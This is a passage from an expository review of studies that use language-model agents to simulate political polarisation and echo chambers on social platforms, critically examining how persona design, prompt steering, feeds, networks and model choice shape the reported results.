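Sarangi and colleagues then moved the agents to a Twitter-like platform, where they could post, repost, reply and like, and varied the agents' design. In the original design, the prompt includes each agent's last opinion whenever the agent updates it. The researchers removed this reminder, replaced the daily summaries with a simpler memory, and substituted a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B. All runs started from a variance of 2.132.

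| Agent design | Rise in polarisation, GPT-4o mini | Rise in polarisation, Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Daily summaries, with reminder | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| Daily summaries, no reminder | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Simple memory, with reminder | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Simple memory, no reminder | 0.26 | 0.17 |

Removing the reminder alone cut the rise by about a third with GPT-4o mini and made agents' beliefs more than twice as volatile. Removing both the reminder and the summaries cut it by 70%. The reminder reports the agent's own last answer, so it is not part of the persona, but it anchors opinions in a similar way. Qwen agents also grew more polarised, but their final beliefs hardly matched their neighbours', so that model produced stronger opinions without much of an echo chamber.

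The reproduction makes it unlikely that the original result was an artifact of one program. It doesn't show what causes the rise, because Sarangi and colleagues kept the personas fixed and report no run without interaction. They did vary the feed, which also changed how far opinions moved apart.

### Two camps without any identity

Polarisation is possible in principle without identities. *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues, October 2026) simulates 100 agents that start with random opinions on a set of yes-or-no issues. The agents are simple mathematical learners, not language models, and have no personas. Each keeps a set of opinions and an estimate of how far it can trust every other agent.

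When one agent states an answer, the listener compares two probabilities: p, that the answer is right given the listener's own opinions, and q, that the speaker is unreliable. The learning rule depends on how well these fit together:

Z = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

Z is high when the listener agrees with someone it trusts or disagrees with someone it distrusts. If p and q are both 0.1, a trusted speaker has said something that seems wrong, and Z is only 0.18. The listener then adjusts its opinion and its trust in the direction that raises Z, changing the less certain one more. Its opinion moves towards those of speakers it trusts and away from those of speakers it distrusts, and each agreement builds trust. In most runs, small chance differences therefore grow until the population splits into two camps that disagree with and distrust each other.

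Caticha and colleagues also assigned each agent to group A or group B at random. Without group bias, the camps were unrelated to these labels. The researchers then made some agents perceive messages from their own group as more agreeable than they were, and messages from the other group as less agreeable. When this bias was common enough, the camps formed along the A/B line and opinions followed, even though the labels carried no information about the issues. A persona line such as "You hate Democrats" could act as this kind of bias and so determine where a population splits as well as how deeply.

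This shows that a population can polarise without demographic identities, but not that language-model agents do. Caticha and colleagues tested whether a language model updates its opinions in the same way. They gave a model invented records to judge, along with another analyst's conclusion and past accuracy, and its opinion moved in the predicted direction in 94.7% of 550 measurements. In a separate test, its trust moved in the predicted direction in 86.0% of 712 measurements. But the prompts supplied evidence about whom to trust, and each test involved a single model's responses, not a population's. The researchers propose testing populations of language agents next.

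The rule also depends on listeners moving away from people they distrust. In Taubenfeld and colleagues' debates, Republican and Democrat agents moved towards each other or towards the model's view, which suggests that distrust of the other party did little to drive them apart.

### An audit of instructions that set the outcome

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) examines how often prompts dictate the behaviour that researchers then report. Its September 2026 version covers 576 simulations from 350 papers published between December 2022 and May 2026. PIMMUR stands for six requirements: profile, interaction, memory, minimal control, unawareness and realism. Minimal control means that prompts should contain only what the simulation needs to run, and nothing that pushes agents towards the expected result. An instruction breaks this rule if the simulation would work without it but the reported phenomenon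 would probably disappear.

Six language models read the prompts and stated goal of each simulation. A simulation failed if at least three of the models found steering. Thirty-five of the simulations concern polarisation and echo chambers. Of those with enough information to judge, 46.4% passed (13 of 28, inferred from the published percentages).

That figure is rough. GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, would have passed only 5 of the 28, while Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash would have passed 20. On a sample of 33 simulations of all kinds, the models' agreement with human judges averaged 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The auditors consider their pass rates upper bounds, because researchers who leave out their prompts may have more to hide. More importantly, the models only read the prompts, and only re-running a simulation can show whether deleting a line would make its result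 disappear.

Of the audit's five re-runs, the one closest to polarisation concerns fake news. Liu and colleagues published the original simulation in 2024. Their prompt included the statement that humans often show confirmation bias and an instruction for agents to do the same. The auditors used 30 GPT-3.5 agents with random names, ages and personality traits. Two agents started with a false story. In each of 20 rounds, every agent talked to three others, reflected and decided whether it believed the story.

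With the original prompt, 56.11% of agents believed the story at the end. When the auditors deleted only the confirmation-bias line, 32.78% did. The difference is 23 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 11.5 to 35.1. The auditors appear to have calculated this interval by pairing runs that used the same story, and treating the 18 runs in each condition as independent would widen it to roughly 6 to 41. When they reworded the prompts to check whether the exact phrasing was responsible, the difference was 16 points.

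The instruction clearly had a large effect, and agents repeated it in their reasoning before endorsing the story. After it was deleted, they asked for "independent verification" and drew on facts from their training. On scientific falsehoods, nearly every run reached complete disbelief within five rounds, which looks like the same pull that Chuang and colleagues found. Deleting the instruction therefore removed one artefact but exposed another, and the auditors had no human data on these stories to show which version was closer to how people behave.

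Another re-run concerns social balance, the theory that friendships and enmities settle into consistent camps because people side with their friends against their friends' enemies. When Llama 3 70B agents read a list of who liked whom, 60.7% of the groups of three ended up balanced, compared with 34.4% when the agents had distinct personalities and had to work out who liked whom from conversation. An agent whose two friends were enemies typically remarked on the conflict and stayed friends with both. Here too, agents tended to get along when the prompt gave them no cue.

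Not every result disappeared when the auditors corrected a study's design. In their re-run of a study of network growth, a few agents still attracted far more ties than the rest. The re-runs aren't a random sample of the 576 simulations, because the auditors chose studies that broke at least one of the rules and had publicly released code.

Models can also infer an experiment's purpose without any steering. Across the whole audit, six recent models correctly identified the aim of a simulation from its prompts in 65.2% of cases. A model that recognises a study of echo chambers may produce an echo chamber because such studies usually find them. Removing partisan lines from a persona wouldn't prevent this if the rest of the prompt still revealed the purpose.

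The audit's first requirement is that agents have diverse profiles, which can include demographics, values, personality or a life story, so it doesn't recommend removing personas. Identical copies of one model risk collapsing into a consensus that reflects the model's bias. The human judges also accepted personality descriptions that the language models tended to flag as steering, because they considered them necessary for a varied and realistic population. The judges were two of the auditors, so they were partly restating the audit's own principles, but the experiments on opinion change support their concern about consensus.

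According to the audit, whether a persona counts as steering depends on the research question. Making most agents highly selfish would spoil a general study of how people share public goods, but it would be fine in a study of how selfish people share them. By the same reasoning, "You hate Democrats" is a fair starting point for simulating how hostile partisans use a platform, but not for testing whether the platform makes partisans hostile, because the prompt has already made the agents hostile.

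## Varying the network and the feed while personas stay fixed

Researchers can also keep every persona fixed and vary the network or the feed. Larooij and Törnberg varied the feed, but their agents chose whom to follow, so each new tie changed what an agent saw next. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, avoided this complication by using a network that agents could not change.

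### Fixed ties and fixed opinions

In the simulation, first released in May 2026, 100 agents discussed whether governments should regulate advanced AI more strictly. Each agent's persona included a short biography, a follower count and a stance from −2 (strongly opposed) to +2 (strongly in favour), but no political party. Agents had eight neighbours on average, though a few hubs had far more. In each of 15 rounds, every agent had a 30% chance of becoming active. An active agent saw up to five recent posts from its neighbours and then posted, reposted, replied or stayed silent. The main runs used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to choose these actions, with 30 runs per condition.

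The prompt told agents that their stance must not change. This prevents the drift towards the model's own view that Chuang and colleagues found, but it also prevents opinions from polarising, so the simulation can only measure who interacts with whom.

Ye and colleagues grouped agents into opponents of regulation, neutrals and supporters, and counted each repost or reply as one interaction. Their weighted same-group edge ratio, H, is the share of interactions that stay within a group. An agent that replies to the same account five times adds five interactions. Stance assortativity, r, corrects this share for chance:

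r = (H − E) / (1 − E)

E is the same-group share expected if partners were random but each group sent and received as many interactions as it actually did. It is calculated by multiplying each group's share of interactions sent by its share of interactions received, then adding the three products. If supporters account for half of both and the other two groups for a quarter each, E is 0.25 + 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.375. As in the friendship networks, a score of 0 means random mixing and 1 means complete separation.

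### Three networks for the same agents

Ye and colleagues built three networks by swapping ties, which changed who was connected to whom but kept each agent's number of neighbours the same. They measured each network's homophily as the correlation between connected agents' stances. The last column of the table is calculated from the two columns before it using the formula.

| Homophily of the input network | Final assortativity | Same-group share | Share expected by chance |
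|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 to 0.10 | 0.142 | 46.2% | about 37% |
| 0.12 to 0.20 | 0.247 | 54.2% | about 39% |
| 0.22 to 0.30 | 0.287 | 53.8% | about 35% |

The personas were the same in all three conditions, so the network caused the differences. A modest rise in initial homophily doubled the assortativity of the agents' interactions, and most of the increase came between the first network and the second.

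However, the researchers built that homophily into the network. Agents can only repost or reply to their neighbours, so an agent surrounded by supporters of regulation will mostly interact with supporters even if it picks posts at random. The final figures therefore combine the network's initial sorting with any sorting the agents added. Subtracting the input measure from the output measure doesn't separate them, because the first uses the five-point stance and the second uses three groups. Runs in which agents picked posts at random would provide the missing comparison.

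Ye and colleagues treat a same-group share of 50% as the threshold between mostly cross-group contact and an echo chamber, and conclude that contact in the least homophilous network is mostly cross-group. That threshold suits two equal groups. With three groups, the share expected by chance is well under 50%, and even the least homophilous network exceeded that chance level by about 9 percentage points. All three networks therefore sort interactions by group, to different degrees.

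### Hubs, feeds and activity

Hubs, the best-connected agents in a network, could matter because many agents see their posts. Ye and colleagues assigned the hub positions to supporters of regulation, opponents, a mixture of the two or random agents, while keeping initial homophily in the middle band. The same-group share was highest with supporters as hubs (75.9%) and lowest with opponents (69.0%). They conclude that hubs affect how strong an echo chamber is, but not whether one exists.

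However, assortativity did not differ significantly between the hub conditions. This measure corrects for how much attention each group receives, so some of the difference in the raw share probably reflects which side collected the most replies rather than how selective agents were. All four hub networks also had much higher same-group shares than the 54.2% in the earlier network with similar homophily, and the share was at least 69% even with random hubs. Some other feature of these networks must therefore have mattered more than which side held the hubs.

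Doubling the feed from 5 posts to 10 raised assortativity from 0.247 to 0.277 (p = 0.014) and the same-group share from 54.2% to 56.8%. Doubling the memory window from two rounds to four had no significant effect, and neither did raising the agents' chance of being active from 30% to 50%. Ye and colleagues did not correct these p-values for multiple comparisons.

In October 2026, the same researchers published a larger follow-up, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which reverses some of these findings. They corrected for multiple comparisons, matched runs by random seed and analysed four models in detail. The table gives changes in assortativity, and an asterisk marks those that were not statistically significant.

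| Change | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being active, 30% to 50% | +0.068 | +0.103 | +0.108 | +0.107 |
| Memory window, 2 to 4 rounds | −0.009* | +0.063 | +0.080 | +0.092 |
| Feed, 5 to 10 posts | +0.001* | +0.010* | +0.015 | +0.008* |
| Persona in prose instead of bullet points | −0.194 | −0.002* | −0.035 | −0.023* |

Activity now matters in every model and the memory window matters in three, while feed size hardly matters in any. Matching runs by seed makes small effects easier to detect, which may explain why the effect of activity appeared only in October, but it can't explain why the effect of feed size disappeared. The 95% interval for the feed-size effect in GPT-5.2 is −0.018 to +0.021, which excludes the 0.030 reported in May, so the earlier result was probably a chance finding.

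A longer feed may do so little because agents have too few posts to fill it. An agent with eight neighbours, each active in 30% of rounds, receives at most about five new posts in two rounds. If the memory window determines how far back the feed reaches, as the layout of the prompt suggests, a limit of ten posts would usually leave such an agent's feed unchanged. More active neighbours or a longer window would supply more posts, and so more chances to pick one from the agent's own side. Feed size could have a larger effect on a busier platform, where the limit restricts what agents see.

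### The same persona in different words

The May paper reports a 76-percentage-point difference in cooperation caused by the format of a persona, but in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma rather than the social network. In this game, two players choose for ten rounds whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects alone earns 5 and the other earns nothing. Ye and colleagues gave both agents a persona that told them to maximise their long-term payoff and look for patterns to exploit. GPT-5.2 agents cooperated about 98% of the time when this text was in prose and about 23% when nearly the same text was in bullet points. The same change made a difference of about 77 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek V3.2.

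These figures bear on whether subtraction can separate the effects of personas from those of interaction, although they do not measure polarisation, because the game has no parties, feed or network. In the October paper, Ye and colleagues also had agents play four scripted opponents, such as one that always cooperates. Switching from prose to bullet points changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by 27 points on average against these opponents, but by 75 points when two GPT-5.2 agents played each other. Switching from prose to a table changed it by 59 points against scripted opponents, but by only 1 point between agents. Interaction enlarged one persona effect and almost erased the other, so neither could have been predicted from play against scripted opponents.

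The follow-up also tested persona format in the social network. The bullet-point version gave an agent's stance as a number with a key to the scale, and the prose version put it into words, such as "strongly oppose". With GPT-5.2, prose lowered assortativity by 0.194, more than the 0.145 difference between the least and most homophilous input networks in May. If assortativity in the bullet-point runs was near the 0.247 reported in May, prose left very little sorting by stance.

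The format affected whom agents addressed but had almost no effect on the type of action they chose. GPT-5.2 agents chose the same type of action in 99.7% of matched decisions, but the same target in only 55.1%. The difference in targets overstates the format's effect, because two runs with identical wording would also diverge somewhat. The model's output is partly random, and early differences alter later feeds. On average over 30 seeds, which is a more reliable measure, prose raised the share of cross-group interactions by about 5 percentage points.

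Assortativity fell by 0.194 with a shift of only 5 points, seemingly because prose concentrated activity on one side as well as making agents slightly less selective. In the formula, assortativity also falls when E rises, which happens when one group sends and receives a larger share of the interactions. In DeepSeek V4 Flash, the same-group share rose by 7 points while assortativity did not change significantly. Studies of the same runs could therefore reach different conclusions depending on which measure they reported.

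Persona format had a larger effect than activity, memory or feed size in GPT-5.2, but a smaller effect than activity and memory in the other three models. These tests changed only how the persona was presented, so they don't measure the effect of changing the biography or the stance itself.

### Seven design decisions in 595 runs

In *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (May 2026), Bück-Kaeffer, Sarangi and colleagues compared a wider range of design decisions by choosing settings at random for each run. They varied the language model, the number of agents (64 to 4,096), the type of network, whether like-minded agents started close together, whether agents saw their own earlier survey answers, whether a biased news account was present, and the mix of personas. They created the personas by training 25 variants of each model on posts from different clusters of social media users, rather than by describing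 them in text. Each variant played part of the population.

Agents read and wrote posts for 2,500 steps and answered a two-option survey question every 250 steps. For each factor, the researchers calculated η², the share of the variation between runs that the factor accounts for on its own.

| Outcome | Leading factor | Second factor |
|---|---|---|
| Change in consensus | Language model, 9.0% | Seeing own answers, 2.8% |
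| Change in assortativity by opinion | Initial homophily, 8.8% | Number of agents, 3.7% |
| Share of agents changing their answer | Number of agents, 23.0% | Language model, 20.0% |
| How easily a classifier detects AI text | Language model, 26.6% | Seeing own answers, 26.4% |

Consensus is the share of agents who give the most popular answer, so a fall means the population is more evenly divided. Neither the type of network nor the mix of personas was among the top two factors for any outcome, and the news account had no measurable effect. The effect of the number of agents on changed answers is probably an artefact, because each agent gets fewer turns when a larger population runs for the same number of steps.

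Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues call the language model the most important choice. For the outcomes closest to polarisation, though, even the leading factor leaves about 91% of the variation to other settings, their combinations and chance. Part of the model's effect on consensus may also come from where each population started:

| Model | Initial consensus | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Minitaur (based on Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.86 | −0.095 |
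| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.85 | −0.055 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | −0.027 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.73 | +0.025 |

Agreement fell more when it started higher. Random changes of mind would produce some of this pattern, because a population that starts near unanimity has little room to move except towards disagreement. The researchers acknowledge that the choice of model is confounded with initial consensus.

The ranking does not show how much persona content matters, because the only persona factor was the mix of trained variants. A separate comparison suggests that how personas are made can matter a great deal. In 72 runs, the researchers used untrained Qwen2.5 7B and gave each agent's age, sex, race and state in the prompt. These agents began in complete agreement on two of the three questions and 91% agreement on the third. On average, 5.7% changed their answer between surveys, compared with 21.0% in the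 151 runs with trained Qwen variants.

Based on the published means and spreads, switching from prompted to trained personas accounts for about 32% of the variation in changed answers among these runs and about 4% of the variation in consensus change. The first figure is higher than any factor's in the main ranking for that outcome, and the second would fall between those for the model and seeing one's own answers. Training also changed the agents' writing style and starting opinions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of persona content. It still shows that these demographic descriptions, which did not mention politics, gave the agents almost no disagreement for a network to sort.

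### Changing personalities on a fixed platform

In *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (September 2026), Bin Tareaf reversed the usual design by varying persona content while keeping the platform fixed. The study covers 991 runs, nearly all with 100 agents. In the main experiments, Llama 3.1 8B controlled the agents for 30 rounds. Each persona gave a name, an age and an occupation, and described each Big Five trait at one of nine levels, from "extremely low" to "extremely high". Opinions could range from −3 to +3, and agents reported them privately every five rounds.

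Bin Tareaf changed either the average level of a trait or how much agents differed from one another. The table shows the main results for gun control and immigration, the two topics in the original design.

| Personalities | Variance of opinions | Replies to the other side | E-I index by opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.26 | 16.5% | −0.36 |
| Very similar | 0.49 | 4.2% | −0.67 |
| More varied | 1.58 | 18.3% | −0.31 |
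| Based on published human norms | 0.48 | 2.8% | −0.83 |
| High agreeableness | 0.80 | 5.2% | −0.51 |

Populations with similar personalities agreed more and had less contact across opinion groups. Bin Tareaf describes them as echo chambers built on consensus, but the index of this contact only weakly supports that description, because it also falls when opinions become lopsided. Assortativity, which corrects for group sizes, averaged −0.022 across the runs with the main model, and no condition changed it by more than 0.024, so the follow networks showed almost no sorting by opinion beyond chance.

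The replies are better evidence. Under high agreeableness, 25 of 598 replies went to the other side, compared with 72 of 435 at baseline. The number of pairs of agents with opposing opinions fell much less, from 4,892 to 4,069, so agents had opponents to answer but mostly avoided them. Describing a persona as highly agreeable is also close to instructing the model to avoid arguments. The result resembles the effect of "You hate Democrats", except that politeness rather than hostility keeps the sides apart.

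When Bin Tareaf extended the experiment to six topics, personality composition accounted for 53.2% of the variation in the variance of opinions, and the topic for 12.3%. The 53.2% can't be compared directly with the 9.0% for the language model in Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues' ranking, because they varied seven settings at once, which adds variation from other sources, while Bin Tareaf held the platform fixed and chose some extreme personalities. None of his runs removed the interaction between agents either, so varied personas may have produced some of the variation in opinions before agents read any posts.

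Changing the network or the feed seldom reversed the effects of personality. When Bin Tareaf removed the original feed's preference for posts from agents with similar opinions, 33 of 36 personality effects kept their direction, and their ranking by size barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.975). He also tried two other types of network, a 50% larger feed, a longer memory, and more and less active agents. High openness reduced the variance of opinions in every case, and high neuroticism increased it. The sizes of these effects varied considerably, with the reduction from high openness ranging from 0.07 to 0.31. These tests do not measure how much the network or the feed changed polarisation on its own.

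Changing the model altered the results more. High neuroticism raised the variance of opinions by 0.27 in Llama 3.1 8B but lowered it by 1.78 in Qwen2.5 7B. Across ten trait conditions in two Qwen models, the effect on variance had the same direction as in Llama in only 10 of 20 comparisons, as expected by chance. The effect of personality diversity was more consistent. Very similar personalities also reduced the variance in Qwen2.5 14B, but hardly reduced it in the 7B model.

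None of these projects varies persona content, model, network and feed together, so no single ranking covers all four. In Bin Tareaf's simulation, persona content had large effects whose direction rarely depended on the feed or the type of network. In the simulation by Ye and colleagues, initial homophily had a clear effect and feed size almost none. The choice of model affects both comparisons because it can determine how much a persona matters and even which way it moves opinions.

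## Personas built from real posts and interviews

A demographic sketch leaves gaps that the language model fills with stereotypes. Adding invented interests does not solve this, because they mostly reflect the persona's party. Real people's posts and interviews contain facts that cannot be derived from their age, religion and vote. How much this material helps depends on which of those facts the prompt includes and how many of them are political.

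### Italian voters with their coalition's opinions

In *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents*, Composta, Fontana and colleagues (2025) used a dataset of 19 million tweets to model 100 agents on Twitter users who discussed Italy's 2022 general election. They ran the agents for 21 simulated days on Y Social, a simulator in which agents post, comment, react, follow and unfollow.

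Each agent's posting frequency, average post toxicity and political coalition come from a user in that dataset. The researchers used retweets of politicians to infer which of four coalitions each user supported, and a single retweet was enough. Age and gender come from general statistics about the platform's users, and the prompt adds five personality traits.

Composta and colleagues based the agents' opinions on coalition positions rather than on the users' tweets. They summarised each coalition's positions on four issues and gave the summary to every supporter twice, once as the party's principles and once as the agent's own opinions. All supporters of the Right therefore start out strongly opposed to new civil rights, to immigration and to the citizens' income, a benefit for people in poverty, and strongly in favour of nuclear power. The researchers also wrote in the prompt that these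 opinions had developed through "individual experiences", although all supporters of a coalition start with the same ones. An ANES-based persona may exaggerate a respondent's answers, but it is built from answers she gave, whereas the calibration here adds real posting habits to a persona that has its coalition's opinions.

The researchers compared the agents' replies with those of real users. For each run, they calculated the share of each coalition's replies that went to its own supporters, and correlated the four simulated shares with the four real ones. They did the same for the twelve shares that went from one coalition to another. With Llama 3.2 3B, the smaller of their two models, the median correlation for replies within coalitions was 0.85 when the feed favoured followed accounts and 0.6 when it was random. For replies between coalitions, the medians ranged from 0.17 to 0.4. The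 researchers concluded that the agents reproduce contact within coalitions fairly well and contact between them less well.

The evidence for good agreement within coalitions is thin. A correlation between two sets of four numbers must exceed 0.95 to be significant at the 5% level, so even a correlation of 0.85 could easily be chance. In the final version, from May 2026, Composta and colleagues added that about 91% of the correlations within coalitions were not significant, compared with about 66% of those between coalitions. Coalition size alone could also produce a positive correlation, because the simulation copies the real sizes. Even if everyone replied at random, the largest coalition would send the largest share of replies to its own side.

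Correlations also don't measure the level of segregation. If each coalition's agents kept to their own side exactly twice as often as its real supporters, the correlation would be 1. The published correlations therefore can't show whether calibration removed the exaggeration. Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2026), in *Don’t Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks*, argue for more rigour in such simulations, and a benchmark that compared levels of segregation would be a good start. Toxicity matched no better than the replies did, even though the prompt for every post sets a level of toxicity, and nearly all of the toxicity correlations were also insignificant.

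Changing the model, the feed or the starting network made no significant difference. Composta and colleagues suggest that agents need more careful cognitive modelling at the start, and that 21 days may have been too short for the feed to have its full effect. The two starting networks may also explain the result. In one, everyone followed everyone, so a feed of followed accounts drew on the same authors as a random feed. In the other, nobody followed anybody, so the feed had no accounts to favour until the agents had formed some ties. The measure also depends on four noisy percentages, so it would detect only large effects. The null result is therefore weak evidence that feeds and networks are unimportant. It is no evidence that the personas are responsible, because the researchers never varied them.

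The agents' opinions mostly drifted towards neutral. In the configuration the paper describes most fully, supporters of the Right and of the Five Star Movement started at opposite extremes on the citizens' income and both moved to the middle. When coalitions started with the same opinion, their medians changed in exactly the same way. The agents' ages, personalities and posting habits had no visible effect on these medians, although a median on a five-step scale hides much of the variation between agents.

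### Thirty political posts

Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, put users' own words into the prompt. They took 1,186 X users who had posted about the 2024 US presidential election and had a model reply, as each user, to tweets that the user had actually answered. The agent's replies can therefore be compared directly with the person's. This isn't possible on the ANES-based platforms, because nobody knows what the respondents would have posted.

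One kind of persona gave only the user's political leaning, as a number from −1 (left) to 1 (right). The other gave the user's name, bio and 30 tweets, without stating the leaning. The researchers ran a large and a small model from each of Google (Gemini and Gemma 3), Mistral and DeepSeek. A classifier then labelled every reply as pro-Democratic, pro-Republican or neutral.

Agents given only the number often failed to take the user's side. The large DeepSeek model wrote pro-Republican replies for Republican users about 45% of the time with the number alone, and 95% of the time with the tweets. But for users the researchers had classed as neutral, the share of neutral replies fell from 71% to 13% with the tweets.

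Even the 95% may exaggerate how often the real users took sides. The researchers scored a user's pro-Republican tweets as 1, neutral ones as 0 and pro-Democratic ones as −1, and called the user a Republican if the average exceeded 0.25. Someone who backed Republicans in 30 tweets out of 100 and neither party in the rest would qualify. An agent that takes sides in 95% of its replies is far more consistently partisan than that person.

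The published reply counts show how this changes the whole conversation:

| Who wrote the replies | Pro-Democratic | Neutral | Pro-Republican |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20% | 48% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V3, leaning only | 15% | 54% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V3, bio and tweets | 63% | 8% | 29% |
| Mistral 123B, leaning only | 22% | 57% | 21% |
| Mistral 123B, bio and tweets | 61% | 13% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, leaning only | 50% | 30% | 20% |
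| Gemini 2.0 Flash, bio and tweets | 42% | 36% | 22% |

For DeepSeek and Mistral, adding the tweets nearly eliminated neutral replies. The three small models also wrote far fewer neutral replies than the users did. More context made most of these models more partisan, but Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was already very partisan when given only the leaning, became slightly less so with the tweets.

The agents also overused partisan markers such as emojis and hashtags. Among pro-Democratic replies, about 13% of those written by people contained an emoji and 4% contained a hashtag. For the large Mistral model, both figures were about 51%. DeepSeek used the rainbow emoji nearly 20 times as often as people did. About 5% of real replies counted as toxic. Agents given only a political leaning rarely wrote toxic replies, but the Gemini models exceeded the human rate once their prompts included the tweets.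 Most models' replies also tended to be more toxic than the typical tweet in the prompt.

In one exchange, the agent picked up the real user's politics but agreed with a tweet from the other side. The tweet had scolded people who planned to abstain or cast a protest vote against Biden, and the real user answered with a warning not to vote for him. The agent began its reply with "Exactly!" and then called "Sleepy Joe" a menace.

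Michailidis and colleagues linked their Republican agents' choosiness to evidence that models caricature right-leaning users more. Nudo and colleagues say this in their introduction, but their own counts mostly suggest the opposite. When the prompt included the tweets, all six models wrote at least twice as many pro-Democratic replies as the users had, and fewer pro-Republican ones. DeepSeek used 19 times as many hashtags per reply as people did on the Democratic side and 14 times as many on the Republican side. For emojis, the ratios were 3.5 and 1.9. In every model, the Democratic ratio was higher for both hashtags and emojis.

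These counts can't settle the question because they group replies by the party each reply supports, not by the user behind it. Nudo and colleagues also report that DeepSeek overused politically charged hashtags slightly more in Republican replies, but their study only weakly supports the view that models caricature the right more than the left.

A larger limitation is that all 30 tweets came from a dataset about the election. The prompt contained little about a user's job, family or football club, so the model had mostly politics to imitate. If mentioning a subject in a persona makes it salient, 30 political tweets should make politics very salient. Nudo and colleagues acknowledge that users' general tweets might have given different results. Their experiment shows that more political evidence can make an agent more partisan, but not how a broader record of the user would affect it.

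### Two hours of interview

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk with 1,052 US adults for about two hours each about their childhoods, families, work and views on social issues. The participants also answered the General Social Survey (a long-running national survey), took a personality test and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview. The researchers then had a model answer the same questions in each participant's place.

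The work first appeared in 2024 as *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. A revision from November 2026 repeats the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, and compares more kinds of persona:

| What the model knew about the person | Matching survey answers | Accuracy gap by ideology |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 60.4% | 7.9 points |
| Interview | 69.4% | 6.9 points |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% | 4.5 points |
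| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 5.2 points |
| (The same person two weeks later) | 79.5% | 5.2 points |

The last column is the difference in accuracy between the ideological groups that the model predicted best and worst. Demographics added almost nothing over giving everyone the most common answer, which would have been right 59.3% of the time. Participants' short descriptions of themselves did no better, at 59.7%.

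Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents*, a summary of the 2024 version, described the interview-based agents as less biased than earlier tools. The revision only partly supports this. Interviews alone did not significantly narrow the gap by ideology, and they widened the gap by race by 1.8 points. Survey answers narrowed the ideological gap, with or without the interview. Gaps by gender were close to zero regardless of what information the model was given.

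Survey answers did so well that they are evidently a reasonable basis for a persona, and the ANES-based platforms also start from survey records. But Park and colleagues included answers to well over a hundred questions, whereas the platform personas use about fifteen kinds of answer and convert some of them into love and hatred. The platforms' fault may therefore come more from this selection and conversion than from the survey.

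Richer personas also reduced stereotyping. The researchers checked whether each agent's answers agreed more with the person it simulated or with a second agent that knew only that person's age, gender, race, ideology and party. Agents with the short self-descriptions agreed with the demographic agent 15.6 points more often than with the person. Agents with both interview and survey answers agreed with the person 3.6 points more often than with the demographic agent.

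The most relevant measure for polarisation is how closely a person's attitudes follow their ideology. Across the survey, the average correlation was 0.26 among the participants and 0.57 among the demographic agents. A population of demographic agents therefore contains too few people with mixed views, such as conservatives who support gun control, and these people give the two sides something to agree on. The richest personas, which included interviews and survey answers, lowered the correlation to 0.38, removing about 60% of the excess. They also closed just over half of the gap in variety between the agents' answers and the participants'.

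The economic games are closer to choosing whom to follow than survey questions are, since they involve sharing with and trusting other people, but the richer personas did not help there. On a scale from 0 to 1, agents with only demographics missed the participant's choice by 0.27 on average, and agents with interviews and survey answers missed it by 0.29. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. Interviews may capture what people believe but not how they treat others. If so, an interview-based agent could have moderate opinions and still repost like a caricature.

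The agents also overreacted to experiments. In five published experiments that both participants and agents completed, effects were a median of 8.2 times as large in agents given demographics as in participants, and 4.9 times as large in agents given interviews and survey answers. Simulations could therefore overstate the effects of interventions as well as understate them, although none of the five experiments concerned social media.

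All of these tests assessed agents individually, without letting them see one another's answers, so the results can't show how a network of such agents would develop. Park and colleagues warn that accurate individuals do not guarantee a faithful population. Among the platform simulations, Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues' trained personas came closest to representing real individuals, but each persona pooled many people's posts. One obstacle to using interviews is their length. A transcript averages 6,491 words, so in a run of 10,000 steps the model would have to process about 65 million words of transcript for the reposting decisions alone. A shorter record might be enough. When Park and colleagues removed 80% of each interview at random, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%, and bullet-point summaries scored 68.7%.

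### Agents with no party at all

Recent work doesn't always use richer personas. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (Li, Wertz and colleagues, November 2026) used 13,835 GPT-4o mini agents to test ways of getting people to engage with reliable news. The personas included an age, a gender, a level of education and an invented name, but no political party.

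At each of 20 steps, an agent saw 40 real tweets and could like, comment, repost or follow. The program drew the feeds at random, regardless of the agent's earlier actions, so there was no feedback between agents. News accounted for 1.1% of the agents' actions with an ordinary feed, 7.6% when the researchers inserted two extra news posts, and 40.8% when they put those two posts near the top. Part of the effect of moving the posts up probably comes from how models read long prompts, since 70% of all engagement with the ordinary feed went to the first three posts.

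Li and colleagues compared the effect of adding news posts to the feed, one of their interventions, with human results from a YouTube experiment published in 2024. They divided the rise in news engagement by the rise in news exposure. The ratio was 1.36 for people, 1.33 for agents with two extra posts and 1.11 for agents with four. A user who picked posts at random would score 1, because news would grow as a share of their picks exactly as fast as it grew as a share of the feed. Even the close match between 1.36 and 1.33 therefore does little to distinguish a realistic agent from a random one. The outcomes also differ, because the YouTube experiment measured watching and the simulation counted likes, comments, reposts and follows.

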